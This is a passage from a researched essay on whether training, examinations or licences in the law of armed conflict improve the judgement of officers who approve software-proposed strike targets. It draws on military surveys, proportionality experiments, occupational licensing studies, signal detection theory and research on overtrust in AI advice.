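The ICRC had already concluded that it is easier to teach people the rules of war than to make them comply. Its study *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004) combined a review of existing research with surveys, including one of about a hundred current or former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia. Almost everywhere, people agreed with general principles such as sparing civilians, but they disagreed on specific questions, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who are helping the enemy.

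They describe a wide gap between what combatants know, believe and do, but their own surveys measured only part of it. They used "application" of the law to mean what people said they intended to do, so the surveys show a gap between accepting a principle and saying one would follow it in a hard case. The evidence for a further gap, between stated intentions and actions, comes from the research they reviewed, including Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience.

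Their explanation relies on "moral disengagement", the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off standards they still hold. A fighter may tell himself that the enemy started it, or that the victims are hardly human. He may also pass responsibility up to whoever gave the order, or spread it across the group. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard think violations more often result from the lack of a clear order to obey the law than from an order to break it.

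An officer in a targeting cell can know every rule in the manual and still feel that someone else made the decision. The analyst has confirmed the building, the software has ranked it, the lawyer has raised no objection and the general wants results. A licence in her name might counteract that feeling, but the effect would come from personal accountability, not from anything she learned on the course.

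Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard recommended teaching the law of armed conflict as law and orders, backed by punishment, without appealing to moral values. They thought it a mistake to treat combatants as morally autonomous. Fourteen years later, in the ICRC's second study, Terry and McQuinn partly reversed this advice. They found that soldiers in the Australian and Philippine armies often cited "army values" as an influence on their behaviour, and that these values had more effect than the threat of punishment. They recommend teaching the law together with the values behind it, so that a soldier rejects an unlawful act because it is "not who we are". Stephens (2015), in *Behaviour in war*, had also questioned the preference for law over persuasion.

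Both studies treat a lecture on the rules as inadequate by itself, so they disagree less than they seem to. *Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* (2015) presents this conclusion as settled in the academic literature. A licensing authority that tested only knowledge of the law of armed conflict would therefore test the part of training that researchers think matters least.

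### What longer training did for American officers

Bell compared three ways of becoming an American army officer: four years at the West Point military academy, part-time training at a civilian university, and a three-month officer school. All three teach the same norms, but West Point devotes many more hours to ethics and the law of armed conflict. Bell surveyed 1,126 trainees at the start or end of these programmes and asked, among other things, whether they would put their own unit at risk to limit civilian deaths.

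New trainees on all three routes were undecided about whether to put civilians or their own unit first, or chose their unit. By the end of their training, West Point cadets placed civilian protection above their unit's safety. The shorter programmes produced little or no change on that question, but they did increase concern for civilians when the trade-off was with a military objective instead of comrades' lives. Civilian university students showed no comparable change over the course of their studies, so growing older and going to university doesn't explain the shift at West Point.

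The similar starting points also make it less likely that West Point simply attracts gentler recruits. But over four years there, cadets also live under military discipline, absorb the academy's idea of what an officer is and may leave if it doesn't suit them. Bell treats the programmes as high and low doses of training, but his data can't separate the effect of extra LOAC training from the effects of these other differences. A licence course lasting a few days would look much more like the short programmes.

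To get evidence closer to conduct, Bell asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. The veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced LOAC more than other leaders did but were no different on general discipline, which suggests that West Point had not merely produced stricter officers. Its graduates also seemed to emphasise ethics and prioritise civilians more, but neither result was statistically significant, according to a note to Bell's article.

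Veterans whose leaders had stressed protecting civilians were much more likely to say that their unit had prioritised it. The relationship remained after Bell controlled for enemy threat, time under fire, morale and several other factors. However, each veteran answered both questions himself, years later, and someone proud of his old unit will tend to rate it well on both. The causation may also run partly the other way, since leaders can more easily preach restraint to a unit that already shows it.

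Terry and McQuinn cite an earlier analysis by Bell that used conflict data instead of attitudes. It suggested that units led by officers with more intensive training committed less violence against civilians, even after allowing for how well the officers led in combat. This is the closest the research comes to linking officers' training to what happened to civilians. But the analysis compares officers from different institutions, so it is better evidence for long professional training than for a course.

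### Leaders and comrades

A survey experiment in the 2018 ICRC study comes closer to separating the effect of a rule from the effect of the group. Bell carried out the research with 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers, who had to advise a commander whether to strike an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some read only that description. Others also read that the unit's legal officer thought the strike would violate the law of armed conflict, that most of the unit considered it unethical, or both.

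Among the Australians, both kinds of information influenced officers more than enlisted soldiers, and had the most effect on officers when the lawyer and the unit agreed. So the law matters to officers, which is encouraging for a scheme that would license people like the supervisor in the targeting cell. But participants were told that the strike was unlawful, whereas she would have to work that out from a video feed, and even experts disagree about proportionality. The result is therefore better evidence for having a lawyer present than for training her in the law.

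The researchers also varied how many comrades opposed a strike that would cause heavy civilian casualties. Opposition from a quarter or half of the group shifted opinion towards restraint, and increasing the share further had less additional effect. If this holds in a targeting cell, training half its members may be better than training only the person with authority to approve strikes. A single licensed officer whose colleagues thought her too cautious would have no support when she objected to a strike.

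Group loyalty can also override official rules. Australia held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in its forces between 1971 and 2009, and new cases continued to appear. *Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce, 2022) reports a survey experiment with Liberia's armed forces, which the United States had helped to train. American instructors teach both respect for human rights and obedience to civilian authorities. When the two conflicted, soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and shared goals first, and those with the most American training did so most strongly. Soldiers may learn cohesion better than law from military courses, which teach both. The experiment measured stated choices, not conduct, but it suggests that more training does not always mean more restraint.

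The choice of instructor also seems to matter. Australian and Philippine soldiers wanted instructors with operational experience and generally rated military lawyers poorly, though junior Philippine soldiers thought highly of civilian lawyers from the ICRC. Junior sergeants and corporals had the most influence on the soldiers below them. Warner and colleagues similarly credited the success in Iraq to leaders talking with their own troops and doubted that the particular film clips mattered.

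An outside licensing authority would want a standard syllabus and independent instructors, so that a pass means the same thing everywhere, but the evidence suggests that officers are better taught by the people they work for. The authority could set the standard and examine candidates while commanders teach the course, although a commander who cuts corners would then teach his officers that he doesn't really expect them to follow the rules.

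The ICRC's findings offer only limited support for such a design. Political Violence at a Glance's *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* notes that the 2018 study had no fully controlled analysis and left open how long norms of restraint last. A survey of soldiers in barracks also can't show how they would act after comrades have been killed, when the temptation to ignore the rules is probably greatest.

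### Ethicists and their dinners

If studying ethics reliably improved behaviour, ethics professors should behave unusually well. In a 2014 study, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They found no issue on which the ethicists clearly behaved better than both other groups. They asked about matters such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and eating meat, and checked some answers against records of behaviour. About 60 per cent of the ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the non-philosophers.

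This doesn't prove that teaching ethics is useless. The ethicists might have behaved worse without it, and learning to argue about morality for decades is different from hearing a practical case for changing one habit. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), Schwitzgebel also reviewed the few studies of students then available, two on honesty in laboratories and two on donations to student charities. They suggested no overall effect, but he considered the evidence too thin for a conclusion.

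A later experiment under the same title did find an effect. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read an article and held a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. The researchers then checked campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others.

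The class changed students' opinions more than their meat purchases. Of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, 43 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. That difference of 14 percentage points was twice the 7-point difference in purchases. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reported early results in 2019 and noted no sign of a rebound over two months. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), 730 more students read the arguments, only half saw film of factory farms, and meat purchases fell again.

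This is better evidence of causation than anything from Iraq, because the first experiment had a control group and cash registers recorded what students bought. But the choice was very easy, since the student faced no enemy and no superior expected her to buy the burger. She also knew what she was buying, whereas the officer may choose wrongly because she doesn't know that the building she takes for a weapons store is a family's house.

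Reviews of ethics courses more generally report moderate gains. A 2017 meta-analysis by Logan Watts and colleagues pooled 66 studies of ethics instruction in the sciences and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation, enough to put the average trained student ahead of roughly two-thirds of untrained ones. Most of the studies measured knowledge, judgement about written cases or attitudes, so the figure mainly reflects those outcomes rather than conduct.

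### At a screen

No study published up to 2026 appears to have measured whether a course in ethics or the law of armed conflict changes the decisions of drone crews, or of officers who approve targets that software proposes. The existing results come from foot soldiers, cadets and undergraduates, and some apply to drone crews and these officers better than others.

The misconduct that declined in Iraq, such as kicking people or wrecking a family's furniture, is hardly possible in a targeting cell. Much of what an officer there might do wrong is a mistake rather than an outburst, such as approving a building after too little checking because the software's output looked certain. Ethics training may make her care more about checking, but she needs different training to learn where the software tends to fail. The finding on willingness to report applies better, because an analyst who notices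 that the cell is barely checking targets before approving them has to decide whether to report colleagues, much as a soldier on patrol does.

Restraint should be easier for the supervisor because she is safe. Combat exposure was the strongest predictor of mistreatment in Iraq, and she has little of that exposure. Bell's shorter programmes also changed attitudes when protecting civilians conflicted with a military objective, but not when it conflicted with protecting comrades' lives. When she decides whether to strike a suspected weapons store, she is usually weighing civilians against a military objective, so a short course might affect her more than it would an infantry lieutenant. But when nearby troops are asking for the strike, she is weighing civilians against the lives of comrades.

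Terry and McQuinn suggest that a drone operator's detachment makes it easier to dehumanise the enemy, but they do not test this. Distance does not remove group pressure either. In February 2010 a drone crew in Nevada watched three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, while American troops in the area expected an attack. Image analysts in Florida reported seeing children. The crew played this down, and helicopters then struck the convoy, killing as many as 23 civilians. The military's investigation called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional. This is a single case, but the crew members were in no danger and would have had training in the law of armed conflict.

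Repetition is the least studied difference. The second survey in Iraq came within four months of the course, and the early meat data covered two months. An officer who approves targets every day for a year will make thousands of decisions after her last class. Most will be uneventful, and each of those makes the next approval look more routine. Renewing a licence every few years would do little to counter this if the effect of the course wears off within months.

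An armed force could test the course's effect on conduct in peacetime. It could give the course to a randomly chosen half of its targeting cells, wait six months, and then include unlawful targets in a simulated shift, without telling the officers which shift would contain them.

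## Whether an examination selects people with better judgement

A simulated shift with unlawful targets hidden in it would show which officers stop attacks on those targets. Comparing their results with their marks in a written examination on the law of armed conflict (LOAC) would be a way to check the examination. No armed force appears to have published such a comparison. An authority that bars people from supervising because they failed an examination is assuming that those who passed would do better in the simulation.

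### Reliability and validity

Specialists in testing judge an examination by its reliability and its validity. It is reliable if an officer would get about the same result with a different examiner, a different version of the questions or on a different day. A licensing examination is valid if its results predict how well officers do the job. A test can be highly reliable without being valid. Measuring officers' height, for example, would give consistent results but no information about their judgement.

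Reliability and validity are usually expressed as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Poor reliability limits validity, because marks that depend partly on luck predict performance less well. In theory, the correlation between a test and job performance can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two examiners' marks for the same papers correlate at 0.5, and so do two reviewers' ratings of the same officers' work, the maximum correlation is √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5, even if the test measures exactly the right skill.

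Even a useful examination gives many wrong results. Suppose 100 officers apply, 70 of whom would supervise well, and the examination passes 80 per cent of the good ones and fails 60 per cent of the bad ones. Then 56 good officers and 12 bad ones get licences, which raises the share of good supervisors from 70 to 82 per cent. But the examination also fails 14 officers who would have supervised well, and leaves the force with 68 supervisors instead of 100.

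Some licensing examinations predict performance at work. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) compared the licensing marks of about 2,500 foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania with the outcomes of about 61,000 of their patients' hospital stays. For each standard deviation increase in a doctor's mark, the patient death rate was about 4 per cent lower. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec who had taken a practical examination in which examiners watched them deal with actors playing patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication received 38 per cent more complaints. Both studies found that licensed doctors with higher marks did better work, but neither could follow people whom the examination had kept out of practice, so they don't show whether the pass mark was in the right place.

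Medical examiners can usually look up the right answer. For the hardest question in targeting law, they would have nowhere to look.

### How many civilians for a headquarters

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree about proportionality. They described the same two attacks to 289 academics in 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. One attack was on the enemy's main headquarters and the other on a relatively small airbase. They told participants that the attacker could not gain the same advantage with less harm, so participants only had to weigh civilian deaths against military value.

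*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, a Hebrew report on the experiment by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), gives the questions and detailed results. Participants first answered the question of distinction, which is whether each target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. The specialists largely agreed. The headquarters was considered legitimate by 91 per cent of the academics and 97 per cent of the officers, and the airbase by 89 and 95 per cent. Among the public, 74 per cent considered the headquarters legitimate and 70 per cent the airbase.

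Those who accepted a target could then permit the attack only if it endangered no civilians, accept almost any number of civilian deaths, set a maximum number of deaths, or say that they had no reasoned answer. The table shows the limits set by people who gave a number, with the median first and the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Target | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
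| Main headquarters | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
| Small airbase | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Even the 40th and 60th percentiles of the academics' answers for the headquarters differed by 100 deaths. A few very large answers raised the officers' average for the headquarters to 11,448, although half of the officers allowed no more than 50. Statman and colleagues proposed a practical standard of agreement, under which the middle half of a group's answers should span a range no wider than the group's median. None of the four groups of specialists (American academics, non-American academics, American officers and Israeli officers) met the standard for either target. The range was 1.15 times the median in the best case, non-American academics judging the headquarters, and 5.43 times the median in the worst, American officers judging the same target.

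Neither discipline nor combat experience explained the spread, since lawyers answered much like philosophers, and officers who had seen combat answered much like those who hadn't. But the American academics and officers tended to allow more deaths than the others did and agreed less among themselves, although American and Israeli officers learn the same rule. About 70 per cent of the academics considered themselves qualified to join an official investigation.

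Suppose an examination question states that an attack on the headquarters will probably kill 100 civilians, and asks whether it is lawful. The median academic would mark "yes" as correct, because their limit is 125 civilian deaths, but the median officer, whose limit is 50, would mark it wrong. Academics would also disagree with each other. Between a quarter and a half of the academics who gave a number set a limit below 100, so two of them picked at random would disagree about the answer 38 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if each tossed a coin.

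The specialists did better in other ways. Members of the public split fairly evenly between "no deaths", "almost any number" and a figure of their own, whereas academics and officers mostly avoided the two extremes. Individual academics and officers also tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the rule requires. The researchers varied details that should make no difference, including the order of the attacks and whether the question began by supposing that 30 civilians would die. Both details swayed the academics, but the researchers found no significant effect on the officers. Officers might therefore make more consistent examiners than academics, though they disagreed with one another nearly as much.

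The law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer, responding to the Hebrew report, found the disagreement less worrying than it first appeared. He attributed it partly to the vagueness of the rule, partly to conflicting moral intuitions, and partly to different estimates of what destroying the headquarters would achieve. An examiner could narrow the differences in those estimates by describing the military advantage in detail, but this wouldn't make candidates' moral intuitions agree.

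Those intuitions vary with political views. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings of suspected terrorists. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) reports that hawks had a 91 per cent chance of judging an operation proportionate, centrists 78 per cent and doves 52 per cent. All three groups were more willing to approve when the goal was more important and the harm smaller, so they were responding to the facts, but from different starting points. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) described six studies in Israel and the United States, most of which used the scenario of an attack on a headquarters in a populated area. An authority that marked such answers right or wrong would partly be selecting officers who share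 its politics.

### Strikes that end badly

Examiners could use real strikes, whose results are known. In 2009 a German officer near Kunduz, Afghanistan, called in American aircraft against fuel trucks that the Taliban had stolen, and the strike killed dozens of civilians. The case inspired one of the three hypothetical scenarios in Broude and Levy's *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (2019). According to Pursuit's *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, they gave all participants the same facts but told some that no civilians had died and others that civilians had. The law judges a commander on the information he had at the time, so the outcome should have made no difference.

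Knowing the outcome of a commander's decision affected how people judged it, an effect known as outcome bias. Expertise reduced the bias somewhat, and Broude and Levy suggest that people with operational experience may be less prone to it than legal experts. An examiner who bases questions on famous disasters will therefore tend to reward candidates for condemning decisions that were reasonable when the commander made them.

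Outcome bias also makes the examination harder to validate. To find out whether high scorers supervise better, the authority needs ratings of their decisions at work. Suppose an officer approves a strike after careful checks and a family then comes home early. If reviewers rate her badly for it, their ratings partly measure luck, and a good examination may appear not to predict performance. The authority could reduce the problem by giving reviewers only the file as it stood when she decided.

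### Marking the weapons store

An examiner might write this question about the building on the officer's screen. Software rates the building as a probable weapons store. Video from the afternoon shows armed men carrying 40 rockets into the ground floor. A family of six lives upstairs. The clinic next door has a red cross on its roof and treats the same men when they are wounded.

The first part covers what the officer may target. Storing rockets in the building makes it a military objective even though people live there. The clinic remains protected because treating wounded fighters is part of its medical work. The family is never a target. An examiner can write these answers in advance, and almost any colleague would agree that a candidate who proposes to strike the clinic is wrong.

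In the second part, the candidate must decide whether six expected deaths would be excessive. Destroying rockets that the enemy will fire at a town tonight matters more than destroying rockets waiting for a launcher that may never arrive, but the law sets no number of deaths that either would justify. The rule is vague enough that JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) questions whether it has any humanitarian value. Two candidates who have noticed everything relevant may still disagree about whether to approve the strike, and an examiner who fails one of them for their decision is marking that candidate's values.

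A third part, on precautions, is easier to mark than the second. A careful officer would ask when the family leaves the house, whether a smaller weapon would destroy only the ground floor, whether anyone could warn the people upstairs and whether the strike could wait. The examiner can give a mark for each, though candidates may reasonably disagree about which steps are feasible.

The part on distinction is easy to mark only because the examiner invented the facts. On a real shift, the officer has to work them out from the video. A written paper can test whether she knows which facts matter, but to test whether she would notice them, an examiner would have to show her footage like what she sees at work.

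### Marks without a single right answer

An examination can screen out people who make clear errors, even if experts disagree about less extreme cases. Just Security, discussing a research paper from the think tank Chatham House, repeats two examples from military manuals. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive, whereas bombing an ammunition depot while a farmer ploughs a nearby field would not. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman, in a reply printed with the Hebrew report, say that experts' judgements converge in such extreme cases, and that the drafters of the treaty may have had only extreme cases in mind when they forbade "excessive" harm.

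An officer who thought that a lone tanker justified any number of deaths should not be approving targets, and a short exam could identify her. But most of the officers in the experiment already avoided the extreme answers, so questions like this would probably exclude few applicants.

A more demanding exam could give marks for reasoning, because an examiner can see whether a candidate has skipped a step in the analysis. EJIL: Talk!'s *Chatham House Report on Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* sets out the order of the steps. The candidate first establishes that the harm would be incidental to an attack on a military objective, then that the operation counts as an "attack" in the legal sense, and only then weighs the attack's expected harm against its anticipated advantage.

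Amichai Cohen, another law professor who responded to the experiment, would give the number even less weight. He argues that proportionality protects civilians mainly through duties of care. Commanders must gather the intelligence that a reasonable commander would gather, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians if a warning would not undermine the operation, and leave the decision to whoever knows most about the effect on civilians. The force must investigate afterwards. Cohen says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had failed to take every precaution. He knows of no conviction for excessive harm alone. If he is right, an examination that tests candidates on these precautions would cover most of what the rule does in practice.

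Kremnitzer suggests ways to make the weighing less vague. A commander could ask how many deaths among his own country's civilians he would accept as justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. Kremnitzer also proposes mock trials to make up for the lack of court rulings, with experienced commanders, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges taking part in the deliberations. If the verdicts were public, examiners could mark answers against them, although another panel might have decided differently.

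The experiment suggests a way to test candidates for consistency, which needs no agreed answer. An examiner could present the same attack to a candidate twice, some weeks apart, with an irrelevant number added the second time, and mark her down if her limit on civilian deaths moves towards that number. The examiner could also raise the military value of the target and check that her limit doesn't fall.

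If examiners mark reasoning, candidates can learn to write what the examiners want, as they can on questions about their beliefs. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, questions whether experts can give any practical guidance on proportionality, and turns instead to virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character. This may be a sound account of proportionality, but good character is no easier to mark than reasoning.

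### A ticked box or a planted error

The other way to test supervisors is to watch them supervise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight satisfies the European Union's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the supervisor "has received adequate training", has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, supervisors monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override the system correctly.

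A checklist is easy to apply, but an organisation can satisfy it without anyone ever catching an error, and a written licence mostly gives the auditor another item to check off. The word "adequate" most needs a definition. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

Empirical tests require people trained in experimental methods, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear whether an organisation should repeat them after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues favour combining the two methods, for example by running an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. Their position paper has no new data, so it doesn't show how often the two methods would disagree.

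Testing one person accurately also takes longer than it might seem. If an officer catches eight of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 44 and 97 per cent. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. But if one target in ten is wrong, she has to judge 1,000 targets to meet 100 errors, which takes nearly 17 hours at a minute each. The examiner could shorten the test by planting errors more densely, but an officer who expects a mistake every other minute will be far more alert than she is at work.

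A long examination can show whether candidates judge later cases differently from early ones. The Israel Democracy Institute also summarises a study of 386,109 American asylum decisions, in which judges granted 33 per cent of the first cases they heard in a day and nearly 60 per cent of the sixth. In a related experiment, people who judged six cases in a row were about as lenient on the first as people who judged only one, and then became more lenient. Leniency in these studies meant siding with the individual against the state, so the results don't show whether a tired officer would approve more strikes or fewer. They do suggest that an examination with one or two scenarios could miss a change in judgement that matters on a long shift.

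Tests of this kind exist, at least in research. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft with advice from an AI system, a task with undisputed answers. Similarly, attack controllers must run an attack in front of an evaluator before they qualify. A LOAC examination could combine a written paper, which excludes people who don't know the rules, with a smaller number of observed sessions.

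### Midwives, teachers and home repairs

More than a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, so economists have been able to measure how licensing affects quality. Licensing can improve quality by keeping out the least competent workers and making the rest train. It can also reduce the supply of workers, which raises prices and leaves some customers unable to find anyone to hire.

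Some of the clearest evidence for licensing comes from childbirth. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) used those differences to estimate that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent. That is about 45 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, starting from 650, a typical rate for the period. Many midwives had little formal training, and infection was a leading cause of death among mothers, so even basic instruction in hygiene could save lives. Because the laws combined training, examinations and inspection in various ways, we can't tell from the estimate how much the examination contributed.

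Licensing seems to do less for teaching. Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger (2008) compared certified, uncertified and alternatively certified teachers in New York City, using six years of their pupils' test scores. Pupils' scores differed by only about 0.02 standard deviations between the groups. Within each group, a teacher one standard deviation better than average raised scores by about 0.1 standard deviations. A teacher's results in the first two years predicted later performance better than certification did. The city had chosen the uncertified teachers too, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if it hired anyone who applied.

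Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2024) studied a large online platform where people hire electricians, plumbers and other home-improvement professionals. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to a verified licence. In a separate survey of more than 5,000 people who had hired such professionals, fewer than 1 per cent gave licensing as a main reason for their choice. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the platform again. Satisfaction is an incomplete measure, because customers cannot see some dangerous faults, such as bad wiring behind a wall.

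A 2015 White House report reviewed 12 studies and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two. The count is somewhat out of date, since the midwife study came later, but two out of 12 is still a poor record for a policy meant to improve quality.

The difference between midwives and teachers probably comes from the kind of mistake that matters most in each job. Hygiene is easy to teach, a midwife who ignores it can kill, and a mother in 1910 had no practical way to check. Good teaching depends more on skills that vary among people with the same certificate. On the home-improvement platform, reviews already gave customers some of the information a licence was supposed to provide.

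The officer's job resembles both midwifery and teaching. Some of her errors could come from ignorance, like a midwife's failure to wash her hands. She may not know, for example, that a clinic keeps its protection when it treats fighters, and an examination could prevent such errors at little cost. The people under the strike can't choose another officer or rate her work, which strengthens the case for a public standard. But most officers have already had some training in the law of armed conflict, so a licence would correct less ignorance than the early midwifery laws did. Much of the remaining skill, such as noticing that the video doesn't match the software's label, is more like teaching. If the New York result carries over, the force would learn more about an officer's judgement from her first few hundred decisions than from her certificate, provided that someone checked them.

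### The missile officers' test

The US Air Force has decades of experience with mandatory examinations for people who control lethal systems. In the early 2010s, its nuclear missile officers took monthly written tests on the weapon, launch procedures and the handling of codes. The pass mark was 90 per cent.

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on tests. Investigators looking into drug use had found that one officer had texted answers to others. The Air Force at first implicated 34 officers, who had either cheated or known about it and kept quiet. The number later rose above 90, close to half of the launch officers at the base. By the end of March the Air Force had removed nine officers from leadership posts there, and the commander of the missile wing had resigned.

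Most of them could apparently have passed without cheating. The Air Force retested nearly all its launch officers within days, and the great majority passed. A score of 92 per cent was enough to pass, but after visiting the bases, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that officers felt they had to score 100 per cent every time, because commanders used the marks as a main, and sometimes the only, basis for promotion.

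The tests may have measured knowledge fairly well when the Air Force introduced them. Once careers depended on a perfect score, a high mark could reflect either hard study or help from a friend, and commanders couldn't tell which. Honest officers were at a disadvantage. Retesting more often would not have helped, since these officers already took the test every month.

The Air Force later made the monthly tests pass or fail, so a perfect score no longer brought an advantage. A licensing authority could do the same by telling promotion boards only whether an officer passed. That would remove the reward for a perfect score but not the pressure to pass. If a targeting cell can't operate without licensed officers, its commander has a reason to want all his officers to pass, so he should not set or mark the test.

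## How well trained people catch a machine's mistakes

The missile officers' tests measured whether they knew the procedures. An officer who approves targets also has to pick out a few wrong proposals from many right ones, much as an airport screener looks for knives in ordinary luggage. Psychologists score this kind of work with signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues have applied to the oversight of AI. The theory gives separate measures of how well the officer can tell wrong targets from valid ones and how readily she objects, and a course might change either.

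### Sensitivity and suspicion

The officer's hit rate, H, is the share of wrong targets that she stops. Her false alarm rate, F, is the share of valid targets that she blocks. Two formulas combine them:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. 10 per cent lies below −1.28, so z(0.10) is −1.28.

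Suppose every proposal makes the officer suspicious to some degree. Wrong targets make her more suspicious on average, but some valid ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity is the distance between her average suspicion of wrong targets and of valid ones, and it is 0 if she can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how suspicious she has to be before she objects. When c is 0, the share of wrong targets she approves equals the share of valid ones she blocks. A positive c means she tends to approve when in doubt.

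Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The officer stops 60 of the wrong ones and blocks 90 of the 900 valid ones, so H is 0.60 and F is 0.10. Her sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53, and her criterion is about 0.51. She approves 850 targets, 40 of them wrong. The table compares her with two invented officers, one whose course only made him more suspicious and one whose course only made him better at telling wrong targets from valid ones.

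| Officer | d′ | c | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 1.53 | 0.51 | 40 | 90 |
| More suspicious | 1.53 | 0 | 22 | 199 |
| More sensitive | 2.50 | 0.51 | 23 | 35 |

Both courses nearly halve the number of wrong strikes, but the suspicious officer blocks more than twice as many valid targets as before. Only higher sensitivity reduces both kinds of error.

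Suspicion still has some value. The suspicious officer prevents 18 more wrong strikes but also blocks 109 more valid targets, about six for each wrong strike prevented. That is probably a good trade if every wrong strike would kill a family and most of the blocked targets could wait until tomorrow. It is a worse one if the targets are rockets that the enemy will fire tonight. Her commander would also notice that she now rejects 277 of every 1,000 proposals instead of 150, and he might give the job to someone else.

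Training in law and ethics probably affects the criterion more than sensitivity. An officer who has thought hard about what a wrong strike does to a family will object on weaker evidence, but she will be no better at seeing that a blurred shape is an ambulance. She might also watch the video longer, which could raise her sensitivity if she has time.

Training in the law itself is an exception, because some proposals are wrong for a legal reason. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 wrong targets the software has described the scene correctly but the law protects what is there, such as a clinic that treats fighters. The officer stops 12 of these 20 before the course and 19 afterwards. She stops 48 of the 80 misidentified targets both times. Her total rises from 60 to 67 without her blocking any more valid targets, so her sensitivity rises from 1.53 to about 1.72. The size of this gain depends on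 how many of the machine's errors are errors of law, and a LOAC course will do little for her sensitivity if nearly all of them are misidentifications.

### Random advice on whom to kill

People without relevant training can be very easy to talk out of a correct answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 undergraduates, and then 423 American adults recruited online, to act as drone operators. On each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

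The robot gave random advice, disagreeing with the participant half the time whether or not the participant was right. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases and the online adults in 67 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72 per cent at first to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. The online adults' accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. Whether the students faced a physical robot or a projection of one made no difference, and in the online experiment a plain machine with a text box was nearly as persuasive as a humanoid.

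The participants took the task seriously. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and people were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than the other way round. The robot also told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. A short course on automation bias would give roughly the same warning, and it wasn't enough here.

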